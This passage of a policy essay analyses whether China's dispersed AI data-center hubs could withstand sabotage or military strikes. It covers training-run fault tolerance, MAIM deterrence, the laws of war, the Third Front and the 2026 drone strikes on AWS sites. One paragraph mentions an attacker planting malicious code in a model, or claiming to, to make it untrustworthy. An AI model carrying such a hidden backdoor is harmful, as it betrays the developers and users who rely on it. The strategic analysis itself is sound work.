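| Three sites, data parallelism | At least one site | 99.9% | 90% |
| Three sites, pipeline | All three sites | 73% | 73% |

The pipeline spread over three sites does worse than the single large site. Data parallelism across the three sites almost never stops completely, but its average speed is no higher than the single site's, because it loses a third of its capacity fairly often, while the single site occasionally loses all of its capacity. The table leaves out the time operators need to restart after each failure and the overhead of sending data between sites. Including either would make the single site compare more favorably.

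A pipeline that stops when a site fails doesn't have to stop for long. If one of three sites fails, the other two could each take over half of its layers and continue at about two-thirds speed, the same as with data parallelism. A trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes of training memory, so one site's share is a little over 5 terabytes, which an 800-gigabit line carries in under a minute. Finding enough memory on the surviving chips and adjusting the schedule would take longer. A team that had prepared for this might lose a few hours, while an unprepared one might lose weeks.

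The developer would also need a copy of the missing layers somewhere else. If the only recent copy was at the lost site, the other two sites would hold only two-thirds of the model, which would not work without the rest, and training would have to resume from an older checkpoint.

This creates a trade-off for China. The pipeline in the Purple Mountain test saved bandwidth, but losing either site would have stopped the run. High efficiency in a cross-site test is therefore weak evidence that the same run could survive losing a site. If low-communication training works at large scale, it is the natural choice for a government worried about attack, because it saves bandwidth and also tolerates losses.

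Every site that holds a complete copy of the model is another place from which a spy could steal it. Easier theft could reduce the pressure to attack. Delaney argues that a country may see no need for sabotage if it can steal its rival's models and stay close behind. But a government that wants to keep its lead might prefer to keep fewer copies, even if that made the training run more fragile.

### Shared links and shared control

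Sites are also less independent than assumed in the table. They may depend on the same network, software, and control center, and a fault in any of these can stop every site at once. If the three-site pipeline also needs a shared network that works 95 percent of the time, the run's availability falls from 73 to about 69 percent.

In data parallelism, too, sites that merge their updates at every step must wait when they can't reach one another, although operators could let one site continue alone. Low-communication training lets each site work by itself for a while, but the copies of the model drift apart if the interruption lasts.

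A failure of the national scheduler would do little harm to a large developer that used reserved lines and its own control software, though its training run would still depend on the fiber. A run that the scheduler had assembled from several owners' machines would depend on both the scheduler and the fiber.

A training project spread across several sites still has one organization in charge. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training and distinguish it from decentralized training, in which many volunteers contribute machines and nobody may be able to shut down the whole run. A Chinese frontier run across hubs would be distributed. The government could order it stopped, so a rival would have someone to negotiate with.

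Distance between sites offers little protection against covert sabotage through code or data that they all share. Delaney suggests that an attacker might plant malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the developer unable to trust it for sensitive work. Extra copies of the model don't help if they all contain the same error. Older versions stored separately might help, but the developer would first have to work out when the error began.

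### Civilian services and the law of armed conflict

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that governments build large AI data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Several of China's hubs are in thinly populated areas and seem to fit this advice, but they serve people in distant cities. A campus in Inner Mongolia may run payment systems or hospital software for customers in Beijing, so destroying it could harm civilians hundreds of kilometers away.

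Two bodies of law apply. The first, the United Nations Charter, prohibits the use of force with few exceptions, mainly self-defense against an armed attack. A rival's training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that norms will change as governments understand the stakes. Their prediction about norms may be right, but no treaty currently defines such a bid as an act of war.

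The law of armed conflict covers how states fight once a war has started. It binds both sides, whoever started the war, according to a Just Security analysis of Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon data centers.

An attacker may legally strike only military objectives. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that the law has no middle category for "dual-use" objects. A data center is civilian unless its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Even then, the attacker may not strike it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions to reduce that harm.

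The Iranian strikes showed how much lawyers can disagree about this test. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the sites supported enemy military and intelligence activities, and also describes service outages at banks. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) judged the attacks likely war crimes. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the sites had served military users, civilian users or both. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that there is a serious case for treating a data center as a military objective if it materially supports intelligence processing, operational planning or AI-assisted targeting.

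A frontier training run is a harder case than any of these because an unfinished model isn't contributing to military action. The attacker would have to rely on the data center's "purpose", which lawyers usually take to mean its intended future use, and show that the developer intended the model for military action. The general fear that superintelligence would make a country too powerful doesn't obviously meet that test.

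Dispersal further weakens the legal case for a strike, since each site has to qualify separately as a lawful target. In the example with 30 sites, a site chosen at random has a 90 percent chance of having no part in the training run. A state that struck three sites on a guess could hardly claim to have taken the required care to verify its targets.

Shared machines also make civilian harm harder to weigh, because an attacker needs some idea of what a site does for civilians, and under a national scheduler that could change from one day to the next. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, discusses whether precautions might require physically separate data centers for civilian and military work, and which governments or companies would be responsible for arranging this. China's program instead pools computing power, which means putting many customers on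 the same machines.

Pooling might make a law-abiding rival more reluctant to attack, but it is not reliable protection. A government that believed it faced permanent domination might attack even if a proportionality assessment weighed against it, and more civilians would then suffer than without pooling.

### Striking a nuclear-armed state

Legal doubts would probably matter less to most governments than the danger of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that eliminating a rival's AI program might not be feasible, and that China and the United States, the two leaders in AI, both have nuclear weapons. It also warns that leaders in a crisis could misjudge their chances because they would have too much AI-generated data and very little time.

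Dispersal makes this worse by requiring a larger attack. A government might try to present a strike on one isolated campus as a limited act, but strikes in several provinces on the same night would look like the start of a general war. The country under attack would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether its missiles, radars and command centers were next.

American analysts have openly discussed attacking Chinese data centers. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers how artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) might affect competition with China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls attacks with missiles and bombs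 the last and most dangerous option. This is much more cautious than TechRadar's headline.

A Chinese state newspaper still reacted furiously. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that the United States and China are both nuclear powers. The editorial makes it harder for Washington to assume that China would treat even a small strike as a contained dispute about AI, although it isn't a statement of nuclear policy and a state newspaper would condemn such talk whatever Beijing planned to do.

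### Does dispersal make deterrence more stable?

The argument that dispersal stabilizes deterrence comes from nuclear strategy. If a country keeps its missiles at one base, an enemy is tempted to destroy them all in a surprise attack, and the country may feel forced to launch them early. Spreading them out reduces both pressures. By analogy, a country with a dispersed AI base has no single site that a rival would start a war to destroy, and it doesn't have to rush its training for fear of losing everything.

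*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States deter theft and sabotage of AI systems by committing itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions. It proposes a detailed, mostly classified policy for officials and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public one for adversaries. Dispersal would complement such a policy because a country that can absorb a first attack has time to choose a measured response.

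However, the nuclear analogy has a serious flaw. Dispersed missiles stabilize MAD because they guarantee retaliation, which makes an attack pointless. A training run that survives an attack doesn't retaliate, and it keeps producing what the rival fears. The rival might see a dispersed training base less as a protected missile force than as a missile shield, which would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

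On this view, dispersal undermines deterrence. MAIM depends on each side's projects staying visible and vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that a rival might see as drastic escalation. They also fear that states with weak AI programs might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's work or stealing its models. The most dangerous time might be before dispersal is complete, when the rival still thinks it can do serious damage but expects to lose the chance soon.

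Which view is right depends largely on what the rival thinks the computers are for. If it expects its competitor to stay only a few months ahead, it can tolerate a dispersed base, and dispersal removes one temptation to start a war. But a rival that expects superintelligence and permanent domination would be terrified of a base it can't disable. The same eight hubs could have either effect, and the rival can't tell from their layout which belief is correct.

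A third argument is that dispersal changes how a rival acts more than whether it acts. Bombing several places in a nuclear-armed country is so dangerous that governments will look for quieter methods. Stokes and Delaney both place cyber sabotage below physical attack on the escalation ladder, and dispersal makes sabotage more attractive by making bombing riskier. Delaney suggests that anyone who favors MAIM should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity at AI data centers, because rivals who can see inside and interfere quietly have less reason to use missiles.

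The partial dispersal that China is building seems most likely to make open attack considerably harder while doing much less to stop espionage or corrupted software. It would become dangerous if developers also blocked these covert methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would then rest entirely on the threat of missile attack and be dangerously unstable. A well-defended network of dispersed hubs would come close to that situation.

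Dispersal also complicates negotiation, the remaining alternative. Inspectors checking that nobody is training a forbidden model can watch one campus fairly easily. With 30 sites, they would have to watch all of them and the traffic between them. Arnold points out that the original MAIM proposal leaves this problem to AI-assisted verification tools that don't exist yet.

The Chinese network might make inspection easier because the government monitors most of the country's large computing centers from a single platform, which already collects some of the data an inspector would want, such as how many chips each center has and how busy they are. But Beijing would have to agree to share those records, and the other side would need a way to check that they were complete. The platform also misses a large share of national capacity, and records of how busy a chip is don't show whether it is training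 a model or answering users' questions.

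## What past dispersal and past attacks show

In 1964 Mao Zedong's government, fearing attack, began the Third Front, a secret campaign to move industry inland and build factories, mines and railways in the mountains of the southwest and northwest. The name comes from a division of the country into war zones, with the coast in the first and the remote interior in the third.

### Factories in the mountains

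Mao proposed the Third Front campaign after reading a report by the military's General Staff in April 1964. According to Meyskens in *Mao's Third Front*, the General Staff warned that most Chinese industry was in fourteen big coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. An early draft of the next five-year plan would have put 70 percent of investment into coastal areas.

Historians disagree about how worried the other leaders were. Barry Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), describes the program as a response to an external threat and says that the other leaders broadly supported it. Meyskens argues that Mao used international tension to overcome their resistance, and that they fully backed him only after the Gulf of Tonkin incident in August 1964, when they feared that the war in Vietnam would spread to China.

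Meyskens estimates that the Party mobilized about 15 million workers for the Third Front and moved nearly 400 state enterprises from coastal cities to hidden sites. The construction cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined. Sichuan's share of national investment rose from 7.5 percent in 1963–65 to 13.3 percent in the following plan, then fell back to 7.9 percent. Naughton dates the main program to 1964–71, while *Third Front Railroads* (2020) puts its end in 1980.

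Remote sites caused problems that a city factory would not have had. One bearing factory in Gansu was 80 kilometers from the nearest city, and its water was contaminated, so trucks had to bring in drinking water. A steelworks at Jiuquan, also in Gansu, produced 620,000 tons of pig iron in 1985 but only 5,900 tons of steel. Building the Chengdu–Kunming railway killed 2,100 workers, and the modern line abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

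Naughton points out in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* that the program also sent some of China's best workers and most sophisticated machines to the mountains, so its spending understates the scarce resources it used. The No. 2 Auto Works spread its plant over several valleys in Hubei, produced very few trucks there and eventually moved to Wuhan. China's best AI chips are similarly scarce today, and any that developers install at a badly run remote site are unavailable elsewhere.

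Naughton writes that many of the plants produced nothing, that others made tiny batches almost by hand, and that the program never brought any concrete military benefit. Nobody attacked, though, and a reserve may still have been worth having even if it was never used. But a plant that produced nothing in peacetime would probably not have produced much in a war, so in many cases the country had paid for a reserve that would have been of little use.

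As part of the program, the government tried to create a military electronics industry in Guizhou, now one of the eight computing hubs. The project ran into immense obstacles. Some of its firms opened offices in Shenzhen as soon as the special economic zone there was established. The Guizhou base later moved many firms to the suburbs of Guiyang, the provincial capital, and substantial operations to Shenzhen. Electronics firms needed suppliers, specialists and foreign technology, which were much easier to find on the coast.

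A data center needs less from its surroundings than an electronics factory does. It imports finished chips, sends its output over fiber and employs few people. Guizhou's failure to become an electronics center in the 1960s is therefore weak evidence that the province can't host a large computing base now, and it already has one.

### A digital Third Front?

Several writers have noticed the resemblance. *Post-socialist imaginaries of the Digital Third Front* (2025) makes the comparison in its title, but it is about how Guizhou has presented itself as a center for big data, not about military planning. In *China’s Hinterland Becomes A Critical Datascape*, Gary Zhexi Zhang directly compares the choice of Guizhou for East Data West Computing with the choice of mountain sites for the Third Front. He writes that both choices were made for geographical reasons, but the reasons he gives for the current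 program are cheap energy, cool weather and a low risk of earthquakes.

The best evidence of a military consideration comes from the internet company Tencent. *Storing data on the margins* (Pan 2022) describes a 2019 meeting, which Pan attended, where a Tencent representative told investors why the company was building a data center inside a mountain in Guizhou. He cited the Third Front and said that about 70 percent of China's data centers were in the southeast. This concentration was a risk, he said, whereas the Guizhou site could keep running through a natural disaster or a war. State television had reported that the site's tunnels met the highest standards of civil air defense.

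This shows that at least one large company considered war when it chose a site, and that it expected the argument to appeal to investors. But the meeting took place before the national program existed, and the representative was there to sell the project. He also had ordinary reasons for the tunnels, which stay cool and so reduce the electricity the servers need.

According to the same talk, Tencent intended to monitor and manage the site mostly from its headquarters in Shenzhen, on the coast. This is a weakness because a data center can survive inside a mountain and still be of little use if the people and systems that run it are elsewhere and nobody on site can take over.

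The two programs differ mainly in purpose. The Third Front's leaders wanted a base that could keep fighting if the coast fell, and Naughton insists that it was not a regional development strategy. East Data West Computing is largely a program for cheaper energy and regional growth. Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* calls the redistribution of data centers a geopolitical move as well as an economic one, but the 2021 plan it describes gave the western hubs work such as offline analysis and backup storage because it tolerates delay.

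The Third Front also shows the risk of relying on published purposes. The phrase "Third Front" did not appear in People's Daily until January 1978. A foreign analyst who read only the newspapers of the 1960s would have found no sign of the country's largest industrial program. The absence of military aims from today's documents is similarly weak evidence that there are none.

However, East Data West Computing would be a poor copy of the Third Front if officials in Beijing secretly meant it to protect AI from attack. The Third Front hid its factories, whereas today's local governments advertise their data centers, publish their capacity and compete for a place in national rankings. Today's planners also approved only ten national clusters, fewer than the fourteen cities that worried the General Staff in 1964.

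### Moving factories during a war

Governments have also dispersed industry after bombing began. Germany spread its aircraft production among many smaller plants in 1944, as Allied raids on the industry intensified. Aircraft output still reached its wartime peak that year. Dispersal was only one reason, since the Germans also reorganized production and concentrated on fighters, which take much less work to build than large bombers.

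Dispersal made the aircraft industry more dependent on transport. Parts that had once moved across a yard now had to go by rail, and a missing engine could hold up an aircraft whose wings and fuselage were ready. Allied attacks on the railways late in the war made these deliveries increasingly difficult.

A model whose layers are split between hubs depends on its network in a similar way, but it can tolerate only much shorter interruptions. A factory can keep a few weeks' supply of parts and continue working while engineers repair the line. The equivalent in the GeoPipe system is the few extra pieces of a batch that a stage starts early. At about 1.5 seconds per piece, ten extra pieces would keep the chips working through a 15-second interruption, but they would stop if it lasted longer. Low-communication training is closer to the German factories, because each site can work for many minutes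 before it needs anything from the others.

The notes to Naughton's 1988 article describe two more wartime moves of industry. About 80 percent of the Soviet Union's military industry was in the west of the country when Germany invaded in 1941, and the Soviets moved more than a third of this capacity east within about a year. China's Nationalist government had made a similar retreat from the Japanese. In Sichuan, producer goods such as machines and metals rose from less than 10 percent of industrial output in 1936 to 40 percent in 1943. Many of the factories, and most likely their best staff, went back to the coast after the war, and Sichuan's production fell substantially.

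Some inland industry lasted because it made economic sense. The Soviet steelworks at Magnitogorsk, in the Urals, was still the cheapest supplier to the Moscow region in the 1950s, even after shipping costs. The western data centers may be more like Magnitogorsk than like the Third Front's bearing factory. They have cheap power, though how much it saves is disputed, and they can send their output east for very little. A site that earns money in peacetime is much more likely to have working machines and experienced staff in a crisis.

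### Damaged data centers in the Gulf

Before 2026, there was little experience of war damage to large commercial data centers. At the beginning of March that year, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The company confirmed that drones had directly struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a facility nearby in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The sites suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

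AWS divides its service into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". These zones are separate groups of data centers, all within 100 kilometers of one another. When one zone fails, the others can take over some of its work. Goel (2026), in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, reported that two of the three zones in the Emirates were significantly impaired at first. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they relied on others that were down. AWS prioritized restoring storage and databases, which many other services depended on.

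*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments, which customers noticed quickly. AP described the disruption as local and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had caused trouble around the world. This fits the expectation that distance between data centers protects much better against physical damage than against faults in shared software.

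The zones were far enough apart that a local fire or power cut would not disable them all, but the same war could reach the whole region. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that AWS can normally lose one data center without much difficulty. If it loses several in a zone, there may not be enough machines left for the work. China's hubs are much farther apart than the AWS zones, though the data centers within each hub may not be.

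Recovery has been slow. AWS warned in early March that it would take a long time (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Later that month, the company confirmed a new disruption in Bahrain after further drone attacks (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, the Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS also announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the three Emirati zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

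AWS told customers from the start to restore their systems from copies elsewhere and send their traffic to other regions. By September most had restarted outside the damaged regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, but the company still had no date for restoring full service. Some customers faced a legal obstacle because the Emirates normally restrict the transfer of data abroad. The government made exceptions for certain organizations, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Chinese customers could move between hubs without sending data abroad.

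The time needed to repair a site is a bad measure of how long its users are out of action. The damaged buildings were out of service for more than six months, Oscar Delaney's threshold for a successful attack on an AI project. But a customer with a recent copy and a rented server in Europe might have been offline for hours or days, while one whose only copy was in a damaged zone lost it permanently. The slow repairs may also reflect the continuing danger in the Gulf as much as the damage itself, since a company has little reason to rush new equipment into a place that could be hit again.

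The sites were ordinary cloud facilities, and large AI data centers are bigger and far more expensive. The Journal's report puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including the chips. A cloud company can afford to keep some spare servers in another country, but few developers could afford to keep a second frontier cluster idle as a backup. A Chinese developer might not be able to get the chips for one even if it had the money.

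### Factories, cloud services and training runs

None of these cases involved a frontier training run, and the differences matter a good deal.

If bombs destroy an aircraft plant, the air force can keep using the planes it already has while the plant is rebuilt. The nearest equivalent in AI training is a saved copy of the model. A full copy of a trillion-parameter model is about 16 terabytes and would take 160 seconds to send over a line of 800 gigabits per second. Sending a copy to another hub every hour would occupy the line less than 5 percent of the time, and if the original site were destroyed, the project would lose about an hour of completed work. The Gulf customers who lost their data had not taken this precaution.

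But to resume training from a saved model, the developer still needs a large number of suitable chips that can work together. Cloud services are a misleading comparison because their work consists of many small, mostly independent jobs that can fit into whatever capacity is available. They can move within minutes if another site already has the data and some free machines.

Suppose a country has eight equal sites, each 71.4 percent busy, like the average Chinese facility in mid-2026. If one site is lost, the other seven have free capacity equal to two whole sites, which is easily enough for the lost site's cloud services. In theory, it is also enough for a training run that had occupied a whole site, but each remaining site has only 28.6 percent of its machines free. The run would have to be split among at least four sites, more than any detailed Chinese test has managed.

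A simpler way to restart the training run would be to give it one of the seven sites to itself. Operators could move that site's ordinary work to the other six, which together have more than twice the free capacity this work needs. This assumes that the site's chips are suitable and properly connected, and that its customers' work can run on the machines elsewhere. Both assumptions are doubtful because China's pool of chips is mixed. Still, this approach requires only the kind of scheduling that the national network is meant to provide.

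China can do this only in part so far. At the last count, the national platform could schedule only a small share of the country's computing capacity, so officials who wanted to clear a large site quickly would probably have to call its owner.
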